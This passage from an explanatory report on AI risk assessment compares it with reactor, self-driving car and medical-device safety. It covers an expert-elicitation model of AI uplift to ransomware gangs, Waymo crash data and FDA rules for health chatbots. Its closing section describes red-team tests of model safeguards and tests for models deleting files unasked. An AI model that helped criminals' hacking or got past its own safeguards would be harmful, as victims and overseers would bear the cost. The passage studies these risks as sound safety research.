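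| Ransom per success | 30% of victims pay $550,000 on average | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery per success | Survey of companies | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The stages of the attack play the part of the pumps and operators in the reactor example. The gang has a 90% chance of collecting the data once it is inside, for instance, and an 80% chance of encrypting the files effectively at the end. With the two costs rounded to $0.8 million, the total is

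10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all ransomware criminals. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, so this check leaves most of the total untested.

The fourth step is to choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help. The researchers chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. In late 2025, the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

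No data connects these scores to the success of real gangs, so the fifth step relies on structured expert elicitation, a set of procedures for collecting expert judgements while limiting bias. In the Delphi method, the best-known version, experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and then revise their own. Murray and colleagues used a variant with a group discussion between two rounds. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. A typical question asked for the probability that the gang would break in if it had an AI model that could solve exercises up to a certain difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, each with a highest and lowest plausible value. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer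 for every level of difficulty.

The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. They also did this for the ransomware scenario to compare the simulated answers with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a more rigorous way to evaluate simulated panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

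In the last step, a computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. The published figures for ransomware come from the simulated experts:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

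The $103 million is not comparable to the $102 million without AI, because the $102 million is a product of best estimates and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average. The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end.

AI seemed to reduce the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out some of the very high values, which by itself lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

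### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

A power company can test a pump a thousand times and count the failures, but data on cyberattacks is harder to collect because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims often conceal the successful ones. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues needed the share that both steal and encrypt data. Their sources gave figures from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources counted different things, and the researchers used 40%. Using 90% would have more than doubled their estimate of the expected damage. For a kind of attack that has never happened, there would be no figures to start from.

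Attackers also adapt. The criminal group Cl0p used to steal its victims' data and encrypt their files, but increasingly it only steals data. The nine models assume that companies' defences stay the same and that the factors don't influence one another. But a profitable attack would attract more gangs, and companies would spend more on security after heavy losses. Modelling these effects would require estimating even more numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that ten factors form 45 possibly connected pairs. They describe an alternative that maps causes and defences across the whole system instead of following separate attacks. It can represent more of these connections, but in its standard form it can't handle feedback loops either.

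AI models change much faster than reactors. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years that WASH-1400 took. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved faster than this trend, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of the institute's tests. Once a model solves every task, researchers can't tell from its score how much more it could do, so they need harder tests and another round of expert estimates.

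To address this problem, *CENTRY* (2026) proposes updating the estimate throughout a system's use and giving each component a share of the total permitted risk, much as Concorde's regulators divided their limit among a hundred failures. This doesn't settle which event to count. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm may be tiny for one conversation but high for a year of conversations with all users. Nuclear regulators settled this by counting per reactor per year. The ransomware estimate is also per year, but it has no equivalent of the reactor because it covers all the gangs in the scenario, whichever AI models they use. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know how much that model adds to the damage. The estimate also assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, so it wouldn't fall if the developer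 improved its safeguards.

Forecasts of cybercrime should be easier to check than forecasts of meltdowns, because ransomware attacks are so frequent that researchers could compare a forecast with actual losses after a year or two. SaferAI had not yet done this when it published *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Jackson and colleagues expect it to be difficult because incident records rarely show whether AI played a part, and because there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with as more criminals use it. For other risks, there is even less data to check forecasts against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds on the same six steps and proposes limits on misuse in terms of expected harm. It can calibrate its cyber model with incident data, but has to rely more on expert judgement for biological weapons.

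### The dispute over false precision

A figure such as $102 million a year can make a series of guesses look like a measurement. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues advised that where data is missing, engineers can still use the trees to work out how an accident might unfold, but they should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to put a number on everything.

SaferAI replies in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that using numbers makes assumptions visible. A company that simply calls a risk low must also be making assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but outsiders can't see them. In the ransomware model, anyone who disagrees with the 40% estimate can change it and recalculate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly wrote in 1995 that PRA often exposes uncertainties but doesn't create them.

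A reader named Fabien made a different objection in the comments on SaferAI's article. He accepted that experts should explain their reasoning, but suspected that they would give better answers if researchers asked them directly about the total damage. Experts may agree on each small question and still disagree about the total, in which case the researchers' formula hides the disagreement. The formula also leaves out things an expert might consider, such as companies using AI to find flaws in their own software. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each may have a different scenario in mind. Defenders also couldn't use a single total to decide which stage of an attack to concentrate on. SaferAI admitted that it hadn't compared the two approaches and said it would like to use both.

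*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to what Fabien suggested. It asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk might be over five years, without requiring them to estimate every step leading to that harm. This approach covers far more risks, but a reader who disagrees with an answer has no calculation to correct.

SaferAI's reply is convincing if the aim is to find out where experts disagree or which defences to improve, but weaker if a regulator wants to set a limit. Suppose the limit for this kind of ransomware were $100 million a year. With a range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, the result would depend more on which part of the range the regulator used than on most of the evidence. A cautious regulator could use the upper end, and one that wanted to avoid unnecessary restrictions could use the lower end.

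Nuclear regulators combine risk calculations with fixed engineering requirements that a plant must meet however unlikely an accident appears, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet et al., 2025) describes. The paper recommends a similar combination for AI, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes and probability estimates for the rest. Engineers can design a reactor's containment building for a known pressure, but AI developers would first have to invent a safeguard that they could specify and test equally well.

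## Self-driving cars: machine learning with a defined task

Unlike an airliner or a reactor, general-purpose AI gets its behaviour from training on data instead of a written design, and it has no fixed task. Self-driving cars share only the first difference. They use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do, but their only task is driving. Researchers can now estimate how often one company's driverless cars crash compared with human drivers, so it is possible to measure the risk of a system that learns from data. But learning from data makes it harder to show before release that a system is safe, and the car industry needed several new standards to deal with that.

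### How car makers grade a hazard

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars. Engineers who follow it list the ways a function could go wrong, such as power steering that turns the wheels by itself, and grade each hazard on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest grade above zero | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1: light or moderate injuries | 3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
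| Exposure | 1: the situation is very rare | 4: the situation takes up more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | 1: at least 99% of drivers could prevent the harm | 3: fewer than 90% could |

The sum of the grades determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed gets the highest grade on every scale, so it is level D. At walking speed in a car park, the same fault would cause lighter injuries and most drivers could brake, so it might not reach level A.

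At level D, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. As in aviation, there is no such figure for software, and developers have to follow stricter design and testing methods at higher levels. In a driverless car, engineers can't lower the level by assuming that a driver will step in.

### What the newer standards added

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road while the car's safety driver was looking at a phone. No part had broken, and the software ran as its developers had built it. US investigators found that the software had classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn, and that its developers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

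*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why stricter programming would not be enough. Methods such as those in ISO 26262 assume that developers' design choices determine what software does. The design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. These methods are still useful for the ordinary code around the model, where a calculation error could make a car accelerate uncontrollably.

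ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a mistake, such as low sun or a pedestrian in a costume. They remove the hazards they know about, or keep the car out of situations where those hazards occur, and then search for unknown hazards in simulations and on the road. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion that the company sets itself.

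UL 4600, published in 2020, covers the whole driverless vehicle. The developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting. An independent assessor must evaluate the safety case. The standard lists many topics the argument must address but requires no particular crash rate or number of test miles. After release, the developer monitors measurements that could show one of its assumptions was wrong.

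ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for the AI components in vehicles. Under it, training and test data need their own requirements and checks. For example, developers of a pedestrian detector would specify how much of the data should show children, darkness or rain, and check that the data matches. These requirements and checks partly replace the links from requirements to code that aviation relies on, although good data doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right thing from it.

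All this work depends on knowing where the car will drive. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. If the domain excludes snow, the company doesn't have to show that the car can find lane markings under snow. Researchers also use the domain to choose which human drivers to compare the car with. Evidence from one domain doesn't automatically carry over to another. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, publishes its crash data on a web page called *Safety Impact*. The page covers only surface streets because Waymo has not yet driven enough on freeways.

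### How many miles would be enough

The obvious way to test a driverless car is to drive it and count the crashes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how far it would have to go. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With miles in place of hours, the formula for testing an airliner without a failure gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse:

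ln(20) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that their death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. If one person died, they would need about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse.

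Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic because the figures were calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. But people fail to report many crashes, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND minimum, but Waymo considers this too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone. The Waymo car wasn't at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison has to count this death. Waymo also combines miles from successive versions of its software, so its figures describe the service over several years and not necessarily the version now on the road.

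Another option is to test a car much as an examiner tests a learner driver. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, this way in simulations and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The tests showed, without evidence from crashes on public roads, that the system was not ready. It had 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

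### What the crash records show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has compared Waymo's cars with human drivers independently of the company. Self-driving car companies must report even minor crashes to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same cities. In its own comparisons, Waymo uses similar police data but adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

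| Type of crash | Analysis | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 64 | About 200 | 68% (60–76%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | Waymo | 271.3 million | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
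| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The ranges are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study by Waymo's researchers, found that Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. In another earlier study, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

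The size of the benefit is less certain than these ranges suggest. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction it reports in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Results also vary by place and type of crash. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes over a longer period. In Austin, IIHS found a rate of reportable crashes 4% higher than for human drivers, but over little driving. Collision Repair Mag, a trade magazine, put Waymo's distance there at about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had only about two crashes at the average rate for the four cities.

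Driverless cars also injure fewer people partly because they often carry no passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the more serious crashes, the absence of passengers accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often someone was hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments show a similar reduction. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag figures are better evidence than the injury figures that the cars crash less.

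Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify which crashes were reportable, much as the IIHS researchers had done. The companies' forms named a police agency for 512 crashes, but the model classified 237 of them as not reportable because the descriptions never mentioned the police. The IIHS count may therefore be too low. Even if the true count were twice as high, Waymo would have had 128 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200.

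These results apply to only one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage and don't have to, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. No official rule requires a driverless car to be safer than human drivers, either. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

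### What the crash rate missed at Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

A crash rate counts this collision as one injury crash, started by a human driver. It leaves out that the Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian and injured her further, which most human drivers would have avoided. It also leaves out that every Cruise car had the same flaw, and the company had to recall 950 vehicles. Cruise's first reports to the federal government omitted the dragging, the most important fact about the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General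 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What driving has that a general-purpose model lacks

Driving is one task, and people broadly agree on what counts as doing it badly. A company can also limit its cars to certain places and weather, because a car can check its location and detect heavy rain. The developer of a general-purpose model can restrict who has an account, but a user who starts by asking about a recipe can go on to ask about chest pain in the same conversation.

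Miles driven are a usable measure of exposure. A mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb, but researchers can adjust for that. Prompts vary far more. A user may ask for a rhyme or a drug dose, or start an AI agent on hours of work. A developer could count conversations about drug doses separately, but would still need to know which users acted on the answers.

Police and insurers had recorded crashes by human drivers for decades before driverless cars arrived. Some uses of a general-purpose model have a similar human baseline, such as the error rate of professional translators. For others, such as giving emotional support, nobody has recorded how well people do or agreed on how to measure it.

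A crash is visible and the car's sensors record it, but someone who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot may discover the mistake a year later or never. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots than for robots and vehicles.

Most of these gaps come from the lack of a fixed task, not from training on data. A chatbot that only booked restaurant tables could use the same kind of neural network as a general-purpose one, but its owner could count its booking errors and compare them with those of human staff. A fixed task isn't always enough, though. Software that only screens job applications may reject good candidates without anyone noticing.

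Training a system on data matters more when its safety must be proven before release. Even for cars, nobody can derive a crash rate by examining the neural network. Waymo was able to release its cars gradually and learn from minor crashes, but that approach is much less suitable for a harm so severe that one occurrence would be unacceptable.

### Can a general-purpose model have an operational domain?

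Khlaaf proposes giving AI systems operational design domains like those of cars. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for its risks to be assessed in practice. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, rather than starting with an evaluation of the model for every conceivable task.

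She also objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its developers intended. In safety engineering, intended behaviour can itself cause harm, as it did with the 737 MAX.

Khlaaf's domains have five parts: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and equipment. Assessors choose an application and work through combinations of the other four. In one example, a system detects skin cancer from photographs, but its training data includes too few people with darker skin. The trigger is a photograph of a patient with darker skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf grades this hazard as critical and probable. Developers then add safeguards and grade the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

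This would fill the first gap in AI safety standards, the missing definition of the system and its use, but it wouldn't supply the measurements. Khlaaf considers how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard an open problem for AI and leaves it to future research. "Probable" in her example is therefore a judgement, whereas IIHS could count 64 crashes.

A domain also has to restrict what the system does. A robotaxi can refuse a trip to a street outside its area. The developer of a general-purpose model can forbid medical use in its terms of service, but the model may still answer a medical question, especially if the user presents it as fiction. If the developer trained the model to reliably refuse everything outside a short list of uses, the model would no longer be general-purpose. A list that included everything customers wanted would again leave assessors with too many uses to assess. Khlaaf's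 examples of application areas alone include 17 fields, from conservation to defence, and each contains many different uses.

It is more realistic to define a domain for each product built on a model. ISO 26262 has a procedure for parts such as computer chips, whose makers often don't know which car the parts will go into. The chip maker writes down its assumptions about how the car will use the chip, and the car maker has to confirm that they are true. A model's developer could similarly state which languages, subjects and kinds of user it had tested the model with, and a hospital supplier could check whether these matched its product. Each product would then have limits that someone could test, even though the model remained general.

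The comparison with a chip is imperfect because a chip's maker can test it against a specification, whereas a model might behave differently once the supplier adds its own instructions or trains it further. The procedure also requires a second company to define the use, and there may be no such company when people use the developer's own chatbot or run a downloaded model on their own computers.

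## Medical advice from chatbots: rules that depend on intended use

A person with a sudden, severe headache could describe it to a program sold for diagnosing headaches or to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Either might answer that they could be bleeding around the brain and should go to hospital. The headache program is a medical device, so its maker has to work out what could happen if the answer is wrong. Medical device law in the United States and the European Union generally doesn't require this of the chatbot's developer, because the developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis.

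Many people use chatbots this way regardless. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for health, 25% used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15%, or roughly 40 million people nationwide, used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that the number of people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health each week rose from 230 million to 300 million in the first half of 2026.

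### How a stated purpose shapes the risk analysis

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition, and it defines the intended purpose as whatever the maker states on the label, in the instructions and advertising, and in its clinical evaluation. If two companies sold identical software but only one intended it for a medical use, only that company would be selling a medical device.

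Device makers in both places normally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker first writes down the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and compares each risk with the acceptance criteria it has set. If a risk is too high, the maker has to reduce it, preferably by changing the design. After release, the maker checks its estimates against what happens in use.

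The intended use affects nearly every number in this analysis. Suppose a company sells its headache program to emergency departments, where 10% of patients with a sudden, severe headache have a bleed. The program misses 2% of bleeds, and the doctor fails to notice one in ten of these mistakes. Half of the patients wrongly sent home die or suffer lasting damage. The chance of serious harm each time someone uses the program is

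0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If the company sold the same program to patients at home, no doctor would check the answer, and the risk would be ten times higher even if everything else stayed the same. In reality, patients at home would also describe their symptoms less precisely, and fewer of them would have a bleed.

A chatbot's developer doesn't know what share of users with headaches have a brain bleed, or whether a nurse or a teenager is reading the answer. ISO 14971 could still partly cover such a product, since a quarter of American adults ask chatbots for a diagnosis and a developer can foresee that use. But device law requires the ISO 14971 risk analysis only if the product is already legally a device. ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable, so even an established device standard does not specify how many missed bleeds are tolerable.

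### Different duties for the same answer

The table compares the main duties under medical device law in December 2026.

| | Program sold for diagnosing headaches | General chatbot asked about a headache |
|---|---|---|
| US, before release | FDA review in most cases | No medical review |
| US, after release | Maker reports deaths and serious injuries to the FDA | No duty to report to the FDA |
| EU, before release | Clinical evaluation, checked by an independent body | No medical review |
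| EU, after release | Maker monitors the device and reports serious incidents | No duty to report to device regulators |
| Analysis of wrong diagnoses | Required | Not required |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will add duties for many medical devices, but they don't apply yet. Developers of general-purpose models already have some duties under the Act, but none of these sets a standard for medical advice.

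The FDA revised two relevant guidance documents in January 2026. One explains which software that supports medical decisions is exempt from device rules under a 2016 law. To qualify, software must give its advice to health professionals, who must be able to review the reasons for it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software also must not analyse medical images or signals. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The other document covers low-risk wellness products, including some that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose.

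*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting it. The FDA's summary of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. That makes sense, because patients are less able than doctors to spot bad advice. But a general chatbot gives patients the same kind of advice and isn't covered by these rules, because its developer doesn't offer it for any particular medical purpose.

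### When a disclaimer is enough

A chatbot can be subject to medical device rules even if its developer says it isn't for diagnosis. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a health version of ChatGPT that uses people's medical records, but said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should regulate it anyway. The agency can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design, and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. On this view, OpenAI's failure to prevent people from seeking a diagnosis is part of the design.

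The law firm Mintz (2023) interpreted the same rules more narrowly. In its view, knowing that people use a chatbot for medical advice would not make that an intended use unless the developer also promoted or encouraged it. This is a strong defence for ordinary ChatGPT, but a weaker one for a feature that has "Health" in its name and compares a user's laboratory results with earlier ones.

The FDA has not yet tested either argument. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in January that the agency would not go after products like ChatGPT or Google for "simply providing information", MeriTalk reported. In September, MedTech Dive, a trade publication, still described commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

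The rule also discourages developers from thoroughly testing their chatbots as diagnostic tools and publishing the results, because doing so would create evidence that they intended people to use the chatbots for diagnosis. A company that only added a disclaimer would have a better chance of staying unregulated. OpenAI still has doctors evaluate ChatGPT's answers, but no device regulator has to approve the tests or the pass mark.

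Courts may become involved before the FDA does. In July 2026 plaintiffs in California accused OpenAI of giving dangerous medical advice. They asked a court to halt ChatGPT's health feature until independent auditors had verified that it was safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). If the court agreed, someone would have to decide how often the feature could be wrong and still pass the audit.

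### What happened when people asked for advice

The most informative evidence about such a test comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

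The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

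| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the people with chatbots at choosing a course of action, and better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it succeeded just under half the time.

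Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of them, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. Many participants had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion, since the models offered 2.2 conditions on average and only about a third were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described a brain bleed in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

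Bean and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients' success at choosing a course of action only weakly predicted real people's success, and their success at naming conditions didn't predict real people's at all.

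The researchers tested the three models between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Newer models would probably do better alone, and one that asked more follow-up questions might draw out some of the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues considered it unclear whether real users would benefit as much, and only another trial with people could settle that. The participants also weren't ill, so the study can't show how someone would behave when frightened or in pain.

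A developer that tested only whether the models could name a condition would have found them nearly perfect. Testing their choice of action would have given it more reason to worry, because the models on their own were wrong in over 40% of cases. But neither test would have shown that people with a chatbot would do no better than people without one. For a regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot, that comparison is at least as important as the model's own score, just as the relevant figure for a driverless car is its crash rate compared with that of human drivers.

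### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. It proposes grading each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares these two scales with probability and severity in ISO 14971, because a mistake is more likely to cause harm when nobody checks it.

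Makers would test a device on standard sets of questions and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One of several ways the FDA lists to do this is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its answers. This could reveal incomplete descriptions of symptoms, but not whether patients would follow the device's advice. Studies in which people use the device and make their own decisions could reveal both.

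The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Lenz points out that the paper doesn't explain how to set requirements for a device whose answers vary, even though acceptance criteria should come from those requirements.

The maker of the finished device would be responsible for evaluating it, even if another company had developed the model inside. The developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, much as a capsule maker can disclose the capsule's ingredients to the agency without revealing them to the drug company. The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in a model they don't control.

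None of this would apply to a chatbot that the FDA doesn't consider a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify which generative functions would count as one. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales, but its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency not to extend the term "device" to software outside the legal definition.

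Device rules can require a maker to study how patients use its product, which is where Bean and colleagues found the largest losses. But these rules don't cover the chatbots that most people consult. A rule for the model itself would cover those chatbots, but a regulator could then approve a model that scores well on medical questions yet helps patients no more than an internet search.

Similar gaps exist in other fields. A tenant can ask a chatbot whether to withhold rent, although a lawyer would need a licence to give that advice. Bank examiners can review the AI that a bank uses to approve loans, but not the chatbot that a customer asks about taking out a loan. The EU treats software intended for grading students as high-risk, but a teacher can use a general chatbot to grade essays even if its developer never offered it for that purpose.

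## Safety tests for AI models: what the scores measure

A safety rule for the model itself, regardless of the use it was sold for, would need a test that any competent laboratory could run. Developers publish long lists of scores with each major model, and researchers have written hundreds of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. But no score measures a model's safety the way crashes per million miles measures a robotaxi's. Many scores measure what a model can do, and the tests of how it behaves rarely show how often or how badly people would be hurt.

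### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a particular ability, such as breaking into company networks. Testers give the model access to a practice network with a known flaw and see whether it gets in. Success proves that it has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given it the wrong tools. Neither result shows whether the model would agree to help a criminal, or whether criminals would try to use it this way.

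Other tests measure what a model tends to do in ordinary use, such as inventing facts, insulting people or deleting files without being asked. They can show that a fault exists and how often it appears in the test. Like any failure rate for a chatbot, that frequency holds only for the mix of prompts tested.

In a test of safeguards, testers try to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it, as an attacker would. A single success proves there is a gap. If they find none, they have shown only that people with their skills couldn't find one in the time they had, and real attackers may have months.

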